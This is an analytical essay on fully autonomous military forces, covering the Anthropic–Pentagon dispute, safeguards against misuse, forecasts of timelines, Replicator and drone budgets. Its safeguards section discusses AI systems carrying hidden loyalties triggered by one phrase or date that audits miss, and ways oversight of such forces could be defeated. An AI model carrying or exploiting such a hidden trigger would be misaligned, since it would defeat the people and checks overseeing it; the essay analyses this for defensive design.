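On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to remove its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company, designating it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company's products from military work.

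Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his January essay that the law was not a sufficient limit. He believes, for example, that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without breaking the Constitution. Sorting through that many recordings used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe them all and work out who is loyal to the government. He also wants safeguards in place before a government relies on autonomous weapons.

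The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools, and that soldiers can't depend on software whose maker might interfere with it. This is a serious argument, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can block an unlawful strike can also block a lawful one, perhaps in the middle of a battle.

The courts have ruled once for each side. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October the company asked the full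 appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Neither ruling settles who should limit the government's use of military AI. The California case depended on whether the government had punished a company for its opinions, and the appeals case depended on whether a supplier's influence is dangerous.

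The government has made a supplier's refusal less effective. The June memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz describes this as largely a response to the dispute. The Pentagon also has eight AI suppliers to choose from on its most secret networks, and it needs only one to agree. If each independently had an even chance of refusing some abuse, all eight would refuse only once in 256 times.

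### What each safeguard would prevent

Safeguards on authority guard against different people, so one that stops a rogue officer may do nothing about a president.

| Safeguard | Failure it could prevent | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must authorise | One person uses the force alone | The leader appoints and dismisses all of them |
| The machines reject unlawful orders | A leader openly orders an attack on citizens | False information, or new software |
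| Independent audits | A developer hides a loyalty in the system | A trigger that the tests never happen to include |
| Several AI suppliers | One company's hidden loyalty controls every weapon | One supplier's system commands all the others |
| Legislative oversight | The executive builds or uses the force in secret | A coup that is over before the legislature can act |

American nuclear forces show the limits of the first safeguard. Two officers have to turn their keys to launch a missile from a silo, so neither can start a war alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The two-person rule does not constrain the people at the top of the chain of command, who are Amodei's concern.

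A better design would give keys to people the leader can't dismiss, such as judges and members of the opposition. Suppose the force accepts an order to operate at home only if three of five keyholders sign it. If each has a 10 percent chance of approving an illegal order, the chance that at least three approve it is less than 1 percent. If each can be reached 95 percent of the time in a real emergency, at least three will be available more than 99.8 percent of the time. Both results assume that the keyholders' decisions and availability are independent of one another. If they all owe their careers to the president, five keys may be no safer than one. Software updates would need the same signatures, because otherwise an engineer could delete the rule.

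A safeguard against unlawful orders can be crude. Drones could be built so that their weapons stay locked inside their own country until the keyholders unlock them, which would not require software that can interpret the constitution. Such a lock might suit the United States, which does most of its fighting abroad, but hardly Ukraine, whose drones defend its own territory every day.

Audits can look for secret loyalties, but a hidden instruction might respond only to one phrase or one date. Testers who try a million random phrases would almost certainly miss it. They have a better chance if they can inspect the training data and the record of who changed the system. Outsiders currently learn very little. After the 2023 revision of the directive, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through its review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The Senate draft would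 give the Pentagon's operational testing office more to check, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, as Liang notes.

Legislatures have traditionally controlled armies through money. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so a president who defied Congress would eventually be unable to pay the troops. Drones don't need pay, so once Congress has bought 100,000 of them, refusing the next budget would stop new production but leave a president with all of them.

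Amodei suggests more direct and immediate oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. The force's permission to operate could expire every 30 days unless the legislature renews it. Legislators could then withhold consent by doing nothing, even if soldiers or drones had locked them out of their building. But a foreign enemy could disarm the force by keeping the legislature from meeting for a month. Some other body would therefore need the power to renew permission in wartime, and a president planning a coup would try to control that body first.

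## What analysts say about feasibility and dates

Nobody seems to have published a date for a fully unmanned force. Forecasts cited in arguments about such a force range from 2027 to the 2050s or later, but most are for other developments, such as AI that can replace programmers or a navy with many unmanned ships.

A date for the whole force depends on when AI can do the thinking, when robots can do the physical work, when armed forces adopt these systems, and when governments remove people altogether. These steps can be years apart. The X-47B drone landed itself on a carrier in 2013, but the US Navy still has no armed carrier drone.

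Most official dates are about adoption. Breaking Defense's *No longer ‘experimental’* (2026) gives projections by two naval officers, Captain Garrett Miller and Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a target for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth gave much larger numbers for cheap attack drones in a talk covered by Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). The military analyst Bill Greenwalt was sceptical, telling Congress in 2023 that the Pentagon couldn't buy drones as fast as it had promised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

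The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the slowest forecast for AI itself. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

| Question | Who and when | Exact event | Conditional on | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Superintelligence | AI automates AI research in early 2027 | End of 2027 |
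| Thinking | The same team, January 2026 | AI that codes by itself, then superintelligence | No deliberate slowdown | Early 2030s, then 2034 |
| Thinking | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI coders | No deliberate slowdown | Mid-2028 |
| Thinking | Amodei, January 2026 | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | Recent progress continues | Within a few years |
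| Thinking | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens this century | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Physical work | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | A million new robots a month | Superintelligence and special economic zones | About 2028 |
| Physical work | Binder, August 2026 | Robot production reaches tens of millions | AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost | A few years after such AI arrives |
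| Adoption | Greenwalt, October 2023 | The Pentagon fields thousands of drones in two years | Normal purchasing rules | Not achievable, with very limited exceptions |
| Adoption | Miller, January 2026 | 11 medium unmanned ships, then more than 30 | None stated | 2027, then 2030 |
| Adoption | Alexander, January 2026 | About 45 percent of the Navy's surface force is unmanned | None stated | 2045 |
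| Adoption | Meink, September 2026 | 500 drones to accompany crewed fighters | None stated | 2032 |
| Adoption | Hegseth, October 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones, then millions | About $50 billion in extra funding | "This year", then "years to come" |
| Removal | Zelensky, 2026 | AI leads battlefield decisions | None stated | As soon as 2027 |
| Removal | Scharre, October 2025 | Swarms of thousands of drones on both sides fight too fast for people to intervene | Armies keep automating | Several decades from now |

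Many of these forecasts are compatible. AI could make programmers dispensable in 2028, as Kokotajlo expects, and armies could still take until the 2050s to fight at machine speed, as Scharre expects. The panel's dates exclude physical jobs, so we cannot infer from them when a robot could replace a welder.

Under Alexander's forecast, more than half the surface force would still have crews. Navy officials stress that the unmanned ships will add to the crewed ones, not replace them. If the Navy keeps 200 crewed surface ships, for example, it would need about 164 unmanned ones to make up 45 percent of the surface force. Starting from 30 in 2030, it would have to add nine a year, compared with about six a year between 2027 and 2030.

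### Where the forecasters really disagree

Analysts disagree about when AI will match human thinking. The panel's dates are about 20 years later than Kokotajlo's or Amodei's. Part of the gap exists because the panel uses a harder test, since beating top professionals in every office job is harder than replacing programmers. But Amodei's "powerful AI" is also a demanding test, so the difference in tests doesn't explain the whole gap.

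*AI 2027*'s forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. In January 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the forecast for autonomous coding moved to the early 2030s and the one for superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo added that the team's estimates had been later than 2027 even when it published the story. The story could still be called a best guess, because the single most likely year may come well before the median.

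According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. The reasons included results from newer models and a revised test of how long a task AI can complete. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the forecast drifted towards FutureSearch's own more conservative one during 2025, then moved sharply back.

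A forecast that moves by about 18 months in one quarter is too imprecise for planning a fleet. Still, later events fit the April estimate better than the January one. In August, Binder wrote that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code and that AI was producing original proofs of long-open mathematical problems. The panel answered in April and May, so its members may well give earlier dates now.

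The other disagreement is about how soon physical production would increase after the advances in AI. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which factories mass-produce robots about a year after superintelligence. Binder allows several years for overall output to double, and leaves open whether the necessary AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, an uncertainty next to which Binder says a few years of slow adoption matter little. This is reasonable for the history of the world economy, but a delay of a few years could decide the outcome of a war.

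### Why it could happen soon

The best historical argument for a fast timeline is Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built at the American government's request during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario used Willow Run as a model and assumed that a superintelligence could do in one year what 1940s officials did in three. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and worked on the scenario, is sceptical of this part but concedes that the objections are only vague heuristics.

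Ford's Willow Run bomber plant is good evidence that a government at war can convert industry in a few years if it provides enough money and support. But Ford could already build and staff factories, and the bomber had already been designed. A fully automated plant would first need robots that could replace the staff.

A more recent example has the same limit. After 2007 the Pentagon rushed thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan because Defense Secretary Robert Gates insisted on it. Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, report that death and injury rates in these vehicles were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. But the programme used only proven technology, and a former manager thought most programmes could never get the same near-unlimited budget and constant support from senior leaders. The example shows that war can greatly speed up the purchase of things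 that already work, but it is weaker evidence that war would quickly produce a ship that can repair itself.

Falling robot prices also support the optimists' case. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder argues that robot bodies have been good enough for decades but lacked competent control, which AI is now starting to provide. If so, better software could make many existing machines useful at once. The sceptics' best reply is that factories need robots that work reliably for months, and a low price doesn't help much if each robot needs a technician beside it.

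AI could also speed up the slow parts of building a force. It can compare designs, write control software, look for faults in simulations and draft contract paperwork. Forecasts that assume a new ship will take as long as the last one are therefore probably too pessimistic.

### Why it could take decades

Better software can't speed up some reliability tests. If a system completes n missions without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 missions, they therefore need about 3,000 missions in a row without a failure. With LUCAS drones at $35,000 each, the test would cost $105 million and could be finished in months at a large test range. Thirty unmanned ships making 17-day round trips would each need 100 voyages, which would take more than four and a half years.

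Optimists reasonably respond that the Navy could accept a higher failure rate for ships that carry no people, and that simulations could replace many of the voyages. But simulations work best for known problems, such as rough seas or a failed pump, and are less convincing when an enemy invents a new way to deceive the ship's sensors.

Navies also change ship designs during construction. The US Navy chose an existing European design for its Constellation-class frigate to avoid delays, then altered it until the two had only about 15 percent in common, and the frigate still ran late. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Retools its Unmanned Programs for Speed* (2025) describes both this and a reorganisation of the unmanned programmes, which began with a pause on all related contracts during a 30-day review. The frigate is probably a poor guide to how long small unmanned ships take, because a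 small ship without cabins or kitchens gives officials less to alter, and builders welded *Defiant*'s hull in 14 months.

The Navy's armed carrier drone shows a different kind of delay. The Navy worked on it for more than a decade, then turned the project into an unarmed tanker, the MQ-25. Hicks and Sherman, who saw parts of this from inside the Pentagon, say people generally blamed cultural resistance for the change, though they allow that the decision may have been right. By September 2025, the Navy had restarted work on an armed version. Better AI would not have prevented the delay, because the drone could already land on a carrier.

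Trust could take longest to change. Scharre told Rodriguez that armies are often conservative because they don't know what works until they fight, and compared today's officers to cavalrymen who were unenthusiastic about tanks. Officers do have good reasons for caution. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would be much larger. Scharre doubts that an AI system trained on past data would cope with an event that has never happened.

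But people can also trust autonomous systems too early. Scharre points to fatal accidents in Teslas whose drivers relied too much on the autopilot. An army could make the same mistake, especially if it were losing, and Zelensky's warning about 2027 concerns a country already at war. Scharre's "several decades" is therefore more convincing as a forecast of when autonomous warfare will be well tested than of when a desperate government might try it.

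### Replicator promised thousands of drones and delivered hundreds

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, which was supposed to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon wanted to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops with machines it was willing to lose.

The military had received hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, attributes this to one former official, but several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) much the same. The exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025).

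Replicator plainly missed its target. If it delivered 900 of a promised 2,000 systems, it got almost halfway, and if it delivered 300 of 3,000, it managed a tenth. T.S. Allen, who had run the programme until a few months earlier, still declared "mission accomplished" and said it had been on track when he left, as Maher (2025) reported in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. Replicator's defenders point to the drones still on the way, and MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had thousands more on contract, but those can't fight until they are delivered.

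Choosing what to buy doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the delay. Hicks and Sherman write that the Pentagon normally takes one to two years to agree on what it needs and select systems. Replicator's staff held these discussions in parallel and finished the first selection in about three months, between late September and Christmas 2023. Greenwalt was therefore right about the deadline but too pessimistic about how quickly officials could decide.

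Hicks and Sherman, who created the programme and want it to look good, blame wider problems for the slow pace of military innovation. Since 2011 the Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under temporary budgets, which largely freeze spending at old levels. American industry wasn't ready to make cheap drones in large numbers, and China dominated the supply of parts. Using AI to write contracts faster would not help with the budget or manufacturing problems.

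Replicator was also small. It had $300 million from a request to move money from other programmes and $200 million in new funding for 2024, and the Pentagon asked for another $500 million for 2025. Divided among 3,000 systems, the first $500 million comes to an average of about $167,000 each. The $500 million might buy several thousand attack drones, but some of it had to go to unmanned boats, underwater vehicles and software. Replicator wasn't meant to remove people from the force, and the Congressional Research Service lists the number of operators needed as an open question.

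The missed deadline is a good reason to add a few years to official target dates, but it doesn't show that the United States can't field drones quickly. A squadron of LUCAS drones was in the Middle East by late November 2025, and US forces used them in the war with Iran the next year.

### What the United States and China are spending

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has absorbed Replicator and tests drones and the software that coordinates them, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million it had in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

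The request is not a budget for a fully unmanned force. Oliverio breaks down $53.6 billion of it:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Software and other work on drones that cooperate | 4.5 |
| Organisation and staff | 4.3 |

Only about 8 percent would go to collaborative autonomy, the part closest to swarming. If the Pentagon spent all $16.9 billion on LUCAS drones, it could buy about 480,000, which fits Hegseth's promise of hundreds of thousands. At 10,000 launches a day, they would last about 48 days.

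Congress is unlikely to provide most of the money. The Pentagon requested only $1 billion for the group through the ordinary budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Novelly's *‘A terrible risk’* (2026) reported that Senate appropriators, who write the spending bills, already doubted in June that such a bill would pass. In November, Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller one might be possible.

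The Senate's draft spending bill would provide some of the money another way. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the group. Even if that comes on top of the $1 billion, the group would get about 7 percent of what it requested. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the Pentagon might buy fewer expensive traditional weapons to pay for drones if reconciliation failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Until Congress passes a final budget, Hegseth lacks the money to pay for the millions of drones he wants.

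The Pentagon asked for about $430 million for unmanned surface vessels, compared with $1.84 billion for a new crewed battleship. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to raise the amount for unmanned vessels to $750 million, while the House Appropriations Committee would cut it to $280 million. Other parts of the budget may include more money for unmanned ships, but these figures are not evidence that the Navy is about to replace its crews.

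China publishes its total defence budget but no figure for autonomous forces. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This estimate is too old to compare with the American request, and it covers too different a category. Spending also might not be the best measure. Scharre describes the rivalry as a competition to adopt AI, and noted in October 2025 that AI made up only about 1 percent of the American defence budget.

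China could also convert civilian factories to military use, and their cost wouldn't appear in a defence budget before then. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to human-level AI but still achieve industrial dominance. China's lead in factory robots makes that possibility worth taking seriously, though its government could also order factories to build the wrong things.

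### What would probably come last

Drones without pilots will probably come first, since Russia already uses some in combat and armies can tolerate losing thousands while improving them. Unmanned ships that carry a single load of one-way drones could follow within a decade or so if a navy were willing to pay for them. A fully automated factory with automated suppliers would probably come last.

Repair is the main reason, because it takes the kind of improvising that robots are still bad at. A ship can postpone most repairs until it reaches port, but then the shipyard has the same problem as the factory.

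The number of suppliers makes full automation harder still. Suppose a drone factory depends on 100 mines, plants and transport companies, and each has a 95 percent chance of working without people by a certain year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 do is about 0.6 percent. The true figure would be higher because progress in robotics would help many suppliers at once, but a few that still needed workers would keep people in the supply chain.

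Armies also have little reason to remove those last people. A technician in a factory far from the front is fairly safe and costs little compared with the drones. Companies might eventually automate the technician's job to save money, but few governments would delay a war plan until they did.

Governments may remove people from command before they remove them from factories, because automating command requires a decision and a software change, while automating production requires thousands of new machines that work. A government that was losing a war could hand over command to AI within days, perhaps long before it was safe to do so, and its factories would still need people. If human-level AI arrives soon and spreads quickly through the civilian economy, however, robots could be able to run the factories while governments still keep people in command.
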